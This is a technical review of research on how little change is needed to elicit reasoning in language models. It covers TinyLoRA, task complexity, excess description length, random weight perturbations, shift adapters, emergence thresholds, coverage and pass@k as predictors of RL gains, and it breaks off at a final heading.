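**Retrieval** gives the model information while it is answering, so it is no longer limited to what its parameters contain. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions whose answers are hard to find. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy by 12 points and cut the share of false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of false answers by over 10 points.

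Search works well when the model lacks isolated facts, such as which artery a branch comes from. It is less obviously useful when the model lacks a whole system of rules, as Qwen3-8B seemed to with chemical reactions, because the model must understand what it retrieves. When the model reads a language poorly, such as Swahili, translating the question helps in the same way, provided that another system can translate the language better than the model reads it.

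## How small a change is enough, and do larger models need less?

A change of 26 bytes can be enough, at least on grade-school mathematics. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the model's GSM8K score reached 91%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models need smaller changes of this kind. There is much less evidence on harder problems, and almost none on very long chains of thought.

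The size of the change matters because a small change can't carry much information. Twenty-six bytes hold 208 bits, about as much as a line of 26 characters, which is far too little to describe how to solve word problems. If such a change produces a large improvement, most of the ability must already have been in the model. But a model that seems to need a large change may also have had the ability already, because researchers may have searched badly for a smaller change or used a training method that wastes parameters.

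### Training 13 parameters

LoRA, the method that Kim and colleagues used on small students, adds the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix W. Even at its smallest setting, that means training about 3 million parameters in an 8B Llama model. An existing variant, LoRA-XS, trains far fewer. It breaks W into its strongest directions, which three fixed matrices U, Σ and V describe, and trains only a small square matrix R that recombines them:

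W′ = W + U Σ R Vᵀ.

TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues introduce, replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u:

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ.

Training adjusts only the weights v₁ to v_u. Many matrices in the model can share the same weights, so there can be as few as one trained number. That number still changes every matrix that uses it, so an update containing very little information can alter much of the model.

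Morris and colleagues trained these parameters with RL on GSM8K, rewarding only correct final answers. The model's score rose from 76% to 91% with 13 parameters and to 95% with 120. Training a single parameter added about 4 points.

Part of this gain probably comes from formatting. In a second set of experiments, training 13 parameters raised the same model's GSM8K score from 88.2%, a figure taken from another team's paper, to 91.8%. The gain is therefore either 15 points or less than 4, depending on how one tests the starting model. The results on harder tests are more convincing. RL on difficult competition problems raised the MATH-500 score from 64.6% to 74.6% when it changed 13 parameters, and to 78.2% when it changed all 7.6 billion.

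Finding those 13 numbers still took a fair amount of training. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each come to 90,000 attempts, and Morris and colleagues also tried several learning rates. A tiny update shows that the model needed little change to improve, but finding that change can still take many attempts.

### Do larger models need smaller updates?

The competition-mathematics experiments allow a fairly direct comparison of two model sizes. Full RL raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by about 15 points for both instruction-tuned models and 22 for the mathematics specialist. The table gives the share of that gain that each update recovered.

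| Starting model | 13–16 parameters | 49–63 | 196–252 | 392–504 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 29% | 47% | 80% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | – | 29% | 70% |

The 7B model recovered about as much with 200 parameters as the 3B model did with 500. Morris and colleagues found the same trend on GSM8K across the Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with larger models needing fewer parameters to reach 95% of their best score. They suggest that models with a trillion parameters might need only a handful for many tasks, but this extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested.

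Qwen2.5-Math-7B had extra training in mathematics, yet 196 parameters recovered only 29% of its gap. Its starting score of 63.6% on MATH-500 almost matches what Wang and colleagues measured for the base version, so the model had probably not been instruction-tuned. If so, it still had to learn to present answers properly, which the other two models could already do. The size of the update a model needs would then depend on how much post-training it has had as well as on how much mathematics it knows.

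Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, the 3B Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K and the 3B Llama model 60%. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved. The two families also responded very differently to RL and token cues, and again Morris and colleagues can't say whether architecture or pretraining is responsible. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make the required update look smaller than it would be for unfamiliar problems.

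### Why SFT needs more parameters than RL

SFT did much worse with updates this small. On GSM8K, it brought the 7B model to 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues estimate that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL to reach the same performance.

Their explanation is that the model has to absorb different information under each method. In RL, the only useful signal is whether an attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit per attempt. The model generates the rest of the attempt itself, and the irrelevant features of that text cancel out over many attempts. SFT trains the model to predict every token of the demonstration. If the model's total loss on a solution is 100 bits and 95 of those come from the author's choice of words, most of a tiny SFT update will go toward learning the wording.

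This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The SFT demonstrations were GSM8K solutions that the model hadn't written itself, and Morris and colleagues note that the results might change if it trained on its own outputs. Some of SFT's disadvantage may therefore come from the solutions' unfamiliar style. The demonstrations were also short, unlike the long traces behind LIMO and s1.

If SFT with few parameters fails to elicit reasoning from a model, RL with the same number may still work. Researchers comparing how ready two models are for elicitation therefore need to use the same training method on both.

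### Measuring the change in bits

Parameters, training examples and prompts are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put them in one unit with their measure, task complexity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, it is

C(T, δ | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

Suppose the task is GSM8K and the target is 70% accuracy. One program might contain a prompt with two worked examples. Another might contain 200 training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them, and a third might contain the trained weights of a LoRA adapter. Each program's length includes the compressed prompt, examples or weights, but not the model, standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

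No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues search for good programs and report the shortest they find. Their figures are upper limits, so a much shorter program may exist. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo-3-32B to 72.2%. One of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better. The 7B model never got above 67.6%, so the larger model did better with 545 bytes than the smaller one did with a program of any length.

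Post-training shortened the programs enormously:

| Model | Best GSM8K score (%) | Length at which scores stop rising |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, random weights | 1.1 | – |
| Olmo-3-7B, pretrained | 67.6 | 5 million bits (about 600 kilobytes) |
| SmolLM3-3B, pretrained | 58.4 | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |
| SmolLM3-3B, post-trained | 82.8 | about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) |

Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. That supports part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, but post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score by 24 points, so it did more than make existing performance easier to reach. Both model families' post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain some of the improvement.

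These upper limits can be very loose. The best program, at 6.2 gigabytes, is about the size of a complete 3B model at 16 bits per parameter, so it probably stored a new copy of every weight. Wang and colleagues' two-token cue raised SmolLM3 to 68.0% on GSM8K, higher than that program did. Choosing two tokens from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes only 33 bits, plus a little code.

The two experiments may not have used the same checkpoint. Vergara-Browne and colleagues mostly used models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, while the cue worked on a base model that had been trained on synthetic reasoning traces. If later pretraining explains the difference, it cut the required change from gigabytes to a few bytes, but if the search missed a good cue, the required change was always small. Testing the cue on the earlier checkpoint would help settle which explanation is right.

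### Can a learning curve separate eliciting from teaching?

Task complexity measures the change itself, whereas excess description length (EDL) measures how much general information a model takes from its training data. It does this by tracking how well the model predicts each new example. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* explains EDL with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical models and the same training questions. Only Alice has the answers, and she sends them to Bob one at a time.

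An answer that the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits to send, so an answer with a probability of one half costs one bit and a surprising one costs many. After each answer, both people train their models on it in the same way, and later answers become cheaper. For n examples,

EDL = (total bits sent) − n × (average bits per new answer after training).

The second term is the number of bits needed to encode n answers with the finished model. The difference measures what the model learned about answers in general. Random answers give an EDL of about zero, because memorising them doesn't help the model predict new ones.

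An invented example shows how EDL might separate the two cases. Two models both start at 10 bits per answer and are at 1 bit after 100 examples. The first already has the ability and needs only five examples to identify the task. The second learns a little from every example, so its bits per answer fall by 0.09 each time.

| Examples seen | Ability already present: EDL per example | Ability learned: EDL per example |
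|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 100 | 0.45 bits | 4.5 bits |

The starting and final scores are identical, but the curves bend in opposite directions. The first few examples carry nearly all the useful information when they elicit an ability. If the examples have to teach the ability, the value of each one can rise for a while, because the model needs many pieces before it can generalise. For a task with 50 separate concepts and examples that arrive at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see every concept at least once.

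A single example can teach a model a lot if the model already has a short list of possible rules. An answer that fits only one of 1,000 rules removes about 10 bits of uncertainty about which rule applies. This plausibly explains how a few hundred traces could have such a large effect on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Learning a format can look like elicitation. A model quickly learns that answers should end in a certain phrase, so EDL per example starts high and then drops even if the model lacks the underlying skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* therefore recommends scoring only the answer tokens. This is difficult with reasoning traces, which can run to thousands of tokens before an answer of perhaps three digits. Words such as "wait" will contribute a good deal to the score if the whole trace is counted, but if only the answer is scored, given the teacher's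 reasoning, the model may need no ability beyond copying the teacher's conclusion.

EDL also measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it solves problems. A small model can get better at predicting a teacher's traces while its own solutions get worse, as seems to happen when training on long traces damages small models. EDL would then be positive even though accuracy had fallen. Studies of long reasoning therefore need to measure the accuracy of the model's own answers as well as EDL.

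### Does random noise reveal nearby experts?

If good reasoning takes only a small change, perhaps a random change will sometimes produce it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding random noise to every weight of a model. They define solution density as the probability that the noise raises the model's score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ is the model's weights and ε is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 for each weight. A density of 10% at a margin of five points would mean that one random change in ten improves the score by five points or more.

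In instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B, density rose steadily with size at every margin tested. At a margin of zero, a noisy model only has to match the original. On GSM8K, none of 500 noisy versions of the 0.5B model did so, while 64% of the noisy 32B models did. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

A margin of zero partly measures how well a model tolerates noise. If the noise had no real effect, about half of the noisy versions would still score at or above the original by chance. The rise from 0% to 64% therefore mainly shows that the same noise badly damages a small model but leaves a large one intact. The rise at positive margins is better evidence that larger models have more improvements nearby.

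Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It creates up to 5,000 noisy models, tests each on 200 problems, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. On GSM8K, it raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 79.8% to 87.1%. The method failed on a 0.1B GPT-2, the smallest model they tried, and helped a 0.5B model a little. Large gains on Countdown began at about 1.5B.

Much of the 3B model's improvement on GSM8K came from formatting answers correctly. When Gan and Isola applied a strict answer checker, 19.0 points of the gain came from problems where the original model had the right answer in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

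### The same gains without changing any weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains without changing the weights, which showed that the gains don't depend on doing so. They froze the model and added a set of random numbers to its output scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. They used the same set for every token of every answer, so the model slightly favoured some tokens and avoided others throughout. They then kept the 50 sets that did best on 200 problems and took a vote among the answers these produced, as in RandOpt.

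They also tried an even simpler method, which samples 50 ordinary answers from the unchanged model and takes a vote. These are accuracies (%) for instruction-tuned models under Gan and Isola's original test conditions:

| Model and test | Original | Noise in weights | Bias on outputs | Sampling and voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 60.4 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
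| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 81.0 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |

Adding noise to the weights and adding bias to the outputs gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 model-task combinations. Voting alone explains most of the gain for the stronger models. Selection matters more for weaker models, as with the 1.5B model on Countdown, because most of their unselected answers are wrong, so voting among them doesn't help much.

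The supposed experts also gained little on their own, and luck mostly determined which ones were selected. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, the best single noisy model gained 11 points on the problems used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. In a smaller comparison on new problems, selected noisy models averaged 69.7%, unselected ones averaged 69.4%, and the original model scored 67.7%.

The measurements still show that random changes to a model's weights do less harm, and more often some good, as models grow. Dufour and colleagues tested no model above 7B parameters, and they accept that useful structure may exist near a model's weights. But their results undermine RandOpt's success as evidence for such structure. They also show that a high solution density doesn't by itself mean a model is close to reasoning much better, since the typical improvement may be only a point or two.

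In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found a similar result with a smaller random search on GSM8K, using 18 models. They tested 300 noisy versions of each model, kept the best 20, and checked those on new problems. For six models, none of the 20 still beat the original. Across all 18 models, an average of 20% did.

### One constant vector per layer

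Gröger and colleagues' main experiment uses a very simple trained change instead of random ones. Their shift adapter learns one vector per layer and adds it to the model's activations at every position, regardless of the input. It resembles the steering vectors that other researchers extract from reasoning models, but training on examples sets its direction and strength.

Across 17 tasks and 18 models of 0.5B to 27B parameters, average accuracy was 62.0% before training, 74.6% with the shift adapter and 74.5% with LoRA. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter had about 43,000 trained parameters and LoRA had 9.2 million. The shift adapter matched LoRA at every model size, so this experiment gives no sign that larger models need only a simpler kind of change.

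Because the vector is constant, the frozen model has to do all the computation that depends on the particular question. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the expertise and that the vector only activated it.

To see whether LoRA works the same way, they split what a trained LoRA adds into its average over all inputs and the remainder, which varies with the input. They then ran the model with only one part at a time. Besides the 17 tasks, they tested styles such as answering in French, simple operations such as copying the input, and two arbitrary rules, a cipher and a lookup task. The cipher replaces the first letter of the input according to a fixed but random key. The lookup task gives an arbitrary word for each first letter. The model could not have learned either rule in pretraining.

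| What LoRA learned | Gain kept with only the constant part | Gain kept without it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Styles | 88% | 33% |
| Simple operations | 92% | 57% |
| Cipher | 84% | 33% |
| Lookup table | 64% | 19% |

The constant part kept the least of the gain on the lookup table, where the model had the most to learn. This is consistent with constant changes being better at eliciting than at teaching. But the constant part kept almost as much of the gain on the cipher as on the ordinary tasks, and two other ways of removing it from the task LoRAs left 75% and 84% of the gain. The constant part is usually enough, but LoRA can often achieve much of the gain without it.

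A more serious difficulty is that a constant vector can teach new facts. When Gröger and colleagues trained a shift adapter directly on the lookup table, it learned the table as well as LoRA did. This isn't surprising, since 26 arbitrary words take at most a few hundred bits to specify, and even the 1.5B model's adapter has 43,000 numbers in which to store them. Success with a constant vector doesn't prove that an ability was already present unless it extends to inputs unlike those in training. TinyLoRA's 208 bits are a much tighter limit on what training could have added.

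Gröger and colleagues' tests during pretraining are more useful for locating a threshold because they keep the model's size fixed. The researchers applied both methods to OLMo-2-7B at 15 points in its training. After 9 billion tokens, either method could raise the text classification score from 57% to 86%. On science questions, neither method scored higher than always giving the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens.

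The two methods also differed early in pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the shift adapter could do so for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter worked for 38 to 41. With more pretraining, a constant shift could elicit what had earlier required a more flexible update. Here the elicitation threshold depends on the method, the task and the amount of pretraining, but not on model size.

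### Do these results apply to long reasoning?

The results on the 17 tasks carry over only partly to competition problems. Most of the tasks require a short answer, such as a yes or no, a topic or one of several options. A constant push can improve performance on these by helping the model output an answer it has already computed. A competition problem may require hundreds of correct steps, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that models trained on few examples fail on such problems mainly because they get individual steps wrong.

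Some evidence suggests that a constant push can do more. On a mixture of six behaviours and tasks that included GSM8K, LoRA kept 83% of its gain when active only while the model read the question, and 12% when active only during the answer. This resembles Wang and colleagues' finding that the opening of a response accounted for nearly all of the improvement from RL. In both cases, an early influence seems to put the model into a better mode, after which it can continue on its own. Gröger and colleagues also cite Sinii and colleagues, who trained one vector per layer with RL and matched fully trained reasoning models on mathematics benchmarks.

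A small change can put a model into a reasoning mode without making every step reliable. In Kim and colleagues' small student models, a few directions gave the models the style of long reasoning but not the ability to finish an answer.

The experiments with tiny updates also did not test long reasoning. Morris and colleagues limited responses to about 3,000 tokens on competition problems, and Gan and Isola to about 1,000, a small fraction of what long chains of thought use on such problems. In Morris and colleagues' comparison, training 13 parameters brought the 7B model to 16.0% on AIME 2024, close to the 20.0% from full RL. Both scores are far below the 55.5% of DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, and these studies did not try to close that gap with an update of a few hundred bits.

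Across the styles, operations and arbitrary rules, vectors trained as shift adapters produced the target behaviour far more reliably than extracted ones, averaging 0.68 against 0.17 for the best extraction method. The failure of an extracted backtracking vector in base Llama-3.1-8B is therefore weak evidence that no constant vector would work there. A better test would be to train shift adapters on long reasoning traces, in that model and in Qwen base models of several sizes, and evaluate them on AIME with room for full-length answers. The results would show whether a constant vector is enough for long reasoning and how strong the base model has to be.

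## Can one tell in advance whether a base model is strong enough?

One can tell only roughly in advance. If a model never solves any of its training problems, RL has no correct attempts to reward, and sampling a few dozen answers per problem usually reveals this beforehand. Predicting how much a model will gain is much harder. Most of the evidence concerns RL, so it applies only by analogy to prompting or to fine-tuning on a few hundred traces.

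### Are thresholds sharp?

Forecasting would be easiest if ability grew smoothly with model strength, because one could then extrapolate from weaker models. But in the chain-of-thought results of 2022, large models appeared to acquire abilities that smaller ones lacked altogether, a pattern researchers called emergence.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates most of this suddenness. Errors compound over the tokens of an answer as they do over the steps of a long trace, so a steady rise in accuracy per token can look like a jump in whole answers. The same happens in a problem with ten independent steps:

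| Accuracy per step | Average wrong steps per solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A model that gets half its steps right would often score zero on 500 such problems and appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on whole answers rose abruptly with model size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence.

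The rise is still steep for someone who needs correct answers, since a proof with two wrong steps is of little use. The argument matters more to forecasters, who can look for progress in individual steps or in rare successes before the benchmark score improves.

Some jumps may be real, though. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that the formula behind part of the BIG-Bench analysis can miss them. The formula divides the total improvement by the typical improvement from one model to the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of only 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, where it still finds discontinuities.

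### Does pretraining loss mark the point?

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain level. This loss measures how badly the model predicts text, in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them throughout training.

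Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of twelve tests. Scores on the other four (GSM8K, its Chinese translation and two multiple-choice exams) stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of the model's size. A smaller model could reach the same loss by training for longer.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option. The curve for this continuous measure changed slope at about the same loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the threshold. They showed no such measure for GSM8K, the test most relevant to step-by-step reasoning.

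Experiments with small models give some support to both findings. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that toy models of most sizes acquired a recall skill at about the same loss. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), training runs that differed only in random seed fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure. A borderline model could therefore end up on either side of a threshold by luck.

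The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' experiment, because loss depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. They checked the general link between loss and performance on LLaMA and Pythia models, but the LLaMA check covered question answering and common sense tasks, which had shown no threshold. Loss is therefore reasonable for tracking one model through training, but it is a poor way to compare Llama with Qwen.

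A more specific kind of loss may predict better. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, measured how well models of 1B parameters or less predicted reasoning traces from frontier models, giving more weight to the parts that matter for the task. This measure predicted the reasoning scores of models up to 32B, and the relationship carried over to other pretraining datasets at 1B to 7B. However, it forecasts how well a larger model will reason, not how much a cheap method will improve it.

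### Forecasting by fine-tuning weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, came closer to the question of cheap elicitation. They found that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models rise above chance, and that more fine-tuning data extends this to weaker models still. They used this to forecast when stronger models would manage the task from a prompt alone:

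1. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of a 3B OpenLLaMA model, nearly all of them at or close to chance when prompted with a few examples.
2. They fine-tuned the checkpoints on different amounts of task data, in many cases only a few hundred examples.
3. They estimated how the loss at which scores begin to rise depends on the amount of data.
4. They extended that curve down to the handful of examples in a prompt.

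The model behind the forecast is

score = A × max(E(D) − loss, 0) + B, with E(D) = k (log D)^α + C.

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E(D) is the threshold. A model whose loss is above E(D) stays at the baseline score B, and one whose loss is below E(D) improves in proportion to how far below it is. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the results.

Snell and colleagues checked the forecasts on 7B and 13B models that they had left out of the fitting. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the real one. For GSM8K and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the forecasts worked using models with about a quarter of the training compute of the first model to succeed. For the other two tasks, the forecasts needed models with about half the training compute of the first to succeed. These are short-range forecasts, since a fourfold increase in compute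 is roughly a model twice as large trained on twice as much text.

Their most ambitious forecast was for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which LLaMA 2 70B solved only 0.16% of problems. After fine-tuning LLaMA 2 models of three sizes, they predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 nats lower than the 70B model's, or at about 325 billion parameters. No LLaMA 2 model of that size exists to test the prediction. If 0.15 nats separates 70B from 325B, an error of 0.1 nats could make the size estimate badly wrong.

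The results also call for caution because the successful tests all involved one model family, and Snell and colleagues compared formulas on the same four tasks they used to judge accuracy. The method can forecast a threshold, but it doesn't settle the dispute over eliciting and teaching, because they don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up its development.

In the formula, E depends on D, so a model can be too weak for elicitation with 100 examples but strong enough with 10,000.

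### Why coverage should predict better than loss

Average loss can hide what matters most for elicitation, which is whether the model gives good solutions a realistic chance. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise. Let π(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the pretraining data, and π̂(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. They define

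Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N],

where y is a response drawn from the data. Despite the name, a low value is good. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too improbable, and so would probably miss in N attempts.

Two hypothetical models show how this differs from loss. Model A gives every response one eighth of its proper probability. Model B gives 90% of responses exactly their proper probability and the other 10% about a billionth of theirs.

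| Model | Average gap from the data (nats per response) | Responses missed at N = 4 | Responses missed at N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.08 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 2.08 | 10% | 10% |

Loss can't distinguish the two models. With four attempts B is better, and with sixteen A is.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes N attempts and a checker keeps the best. The result assumes that the pretraining data contains good solutions. For RL, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

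Coverage's advantage over loss as a predictor grows with the length of the response. A gap of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 10,000-token chain of thought, so a guarantee based on loss alone would then require more than 10^43 attempts, which makes it useless as a forecast. Chen and colleagues show that ordinary next-token training can achieve good coverage without this dependence on length.

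In experiments with small models on a graph puzzle, loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted success over many attempts. No one can calculate coverage for an ordinary base model, because the true probability of a response in the pretraining data is unknown, so in practice researchers have to use pass@k as a proxy.

### When does RL get a signal?

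The usual RL method for reasoning, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that did better than average. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. With eight attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8.

| Success rate per attempt | Problems with a signal, 8 attempts | Problems with a signal, 64 attempts |
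|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

When the model's success rate is 0.1%, fewer than 1% of the problems in each round are useful for training, compared with about a third when it is 5%.

These figures assume that every problem is equally hard for the model. A model could also average 5% by always solving one problem in twenty and never solving the rest, and RL would then get no signal. Pass@1 is 5% in both cases, but pass@8 is 34% in the first and 5% in the second. This is one reason to measure pass@k before RL.

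Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this idea on three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The task was to apply two operations to a five-digit string. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451, and the other adds three to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. Qu trained the models on each operation separately, gave some of them examples that combined the two, and then ran the same RL on all of them. These are results on 150 new combinations:

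| Model | Combined examples | Pass@1 before RL (%) | Pass@64 before RL (%) | Pass@1 after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2 | 53.3 | 86.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 |

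Without combined examples, every model performed the separate operations almost perfectly but solved none of the combinations. Multiplying the accuracies of the individual steps would have predicted near-perfect scores. Forecasts based on individual steps therefore also require a test of whether the model can choose and connect them.

Gemma is only an apparent exception to the rule that RL needs successes beforehand. Qu later found that it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts in the test before RL would have produced no successes nearly two times in three. A score of zero on a modest sample is therefore a warning that RL may fail, but it doesn't prove that RL will fail.

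### How well do the practical predictors work?

Pass@k has the best record for choosing between versions of the same model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, fine-tuned many versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, then ran RL on them. They compared predictors by rank correlation, where 1 means that the predictor puts the final models in exactly the right order:

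| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and repetition | Llama | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and repetition | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@1 was misleading because repeating the same examples, or training only on short ones, could raise it while leaving less room for RL to improve the model. Loss on reasoning examples held out from fine-tuning also worked well, but only for comparing versions trained on the same dataset.

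Kang and colleagues also fitted a formula to half the versions and used it to predict the others. This tested the formula on unseen models, but not on unseen model families. Qwen3-4B didn't fit the pattern. Its versions scored about the same after RL regardless of their scores before it, so there was little variation for any predictor to explain.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1B model from scratch and ran RL on checkpoints from that training. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised the model's GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%, although this figure comes from runs that worked, and some runs on such early checkpoints failed. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards. This pattern would appear to some extent even if every checkpoint gained the same amount, so it is weak evidence that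 pass@k predicts how much RL helps.

Bansal and colleagues also found that a 4B model started higher on MATH than the 1B model but didn't gain more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the 1B model's pretraining made its gains much larger. Giving RL more attempts per problem didn't change the final result. Calculating when RL gets a signal may therefore be more useful for predicting whether learning can start than where it ends.

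*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) measured gains on individual problems across 18 RL and related training runs. The runs started from two 1.5B models, one already distilled from DeepSeek R1, and the study used problems that each starting model rarely solved. Different runs from the same model largely improved performance on the same problems. But signals available before training, including pass rates and the probability the model gave to a correct solution, explained only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in these gains. They explained over half of the variation in final accuracy, which confirms that a model's final score is easier to predict than its gain.

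The results of an existing training run predicted a new run's gains better than all the earlier signals combined. The average rank correlation was 0.52 for one model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the combined signals. This only works when both runs start from the same model, since gains on the two starting models correlated at just 0.25. Someone working with a popular base model can use other people's trained versions as a guide, but a new base model has no such versions.

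Checking and backtracking are easy to count in a base model's answers, and they plausibly predict how well the model will respond to RL. Gandhi and colleagues found that adding these habits to Llama greatly improved its response. However, counting words such as "wait" doesn't show whether the checks catch errors. Luo and colleagues' small models began to reflect much more often just as their accuracy fell.

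The table compares the tests on models or training runs that researchers had not used to fit the predictor.

| Predictor | Test on unseen models or runs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k | Kang and colleagues: other fine-tuned versions of the same two models | New model families |
| Pretraining loss | Du and colleagues: LLaMA and Pythia, general trend only | Whether the thresholds carry over |
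| Loss on frontier reasoning traces | Koh and colleagues: models with other pretraining data | Gains from cheap methods |
| Checking and backtracking | None in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, though adding the habits helped | Whether counts predict gains in new models |
| Fine-tuning weaker models | Snell and colleagues: 7B and 13B models from the same family | Other families and long reasoning |
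| An earlier training run | Duan: new runs from the same starting model | New base models |

When the method is training on a few hundred long traces, the most direct test is a small trial of it. The trial must run long enough to get past the early dip that Ren and colleagues saw in their 14B model. Measuring pass@k first is still worthwhile because it needs no training and can reveal a fair number of successes that a low score hides.

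### What can evaluators rule out?

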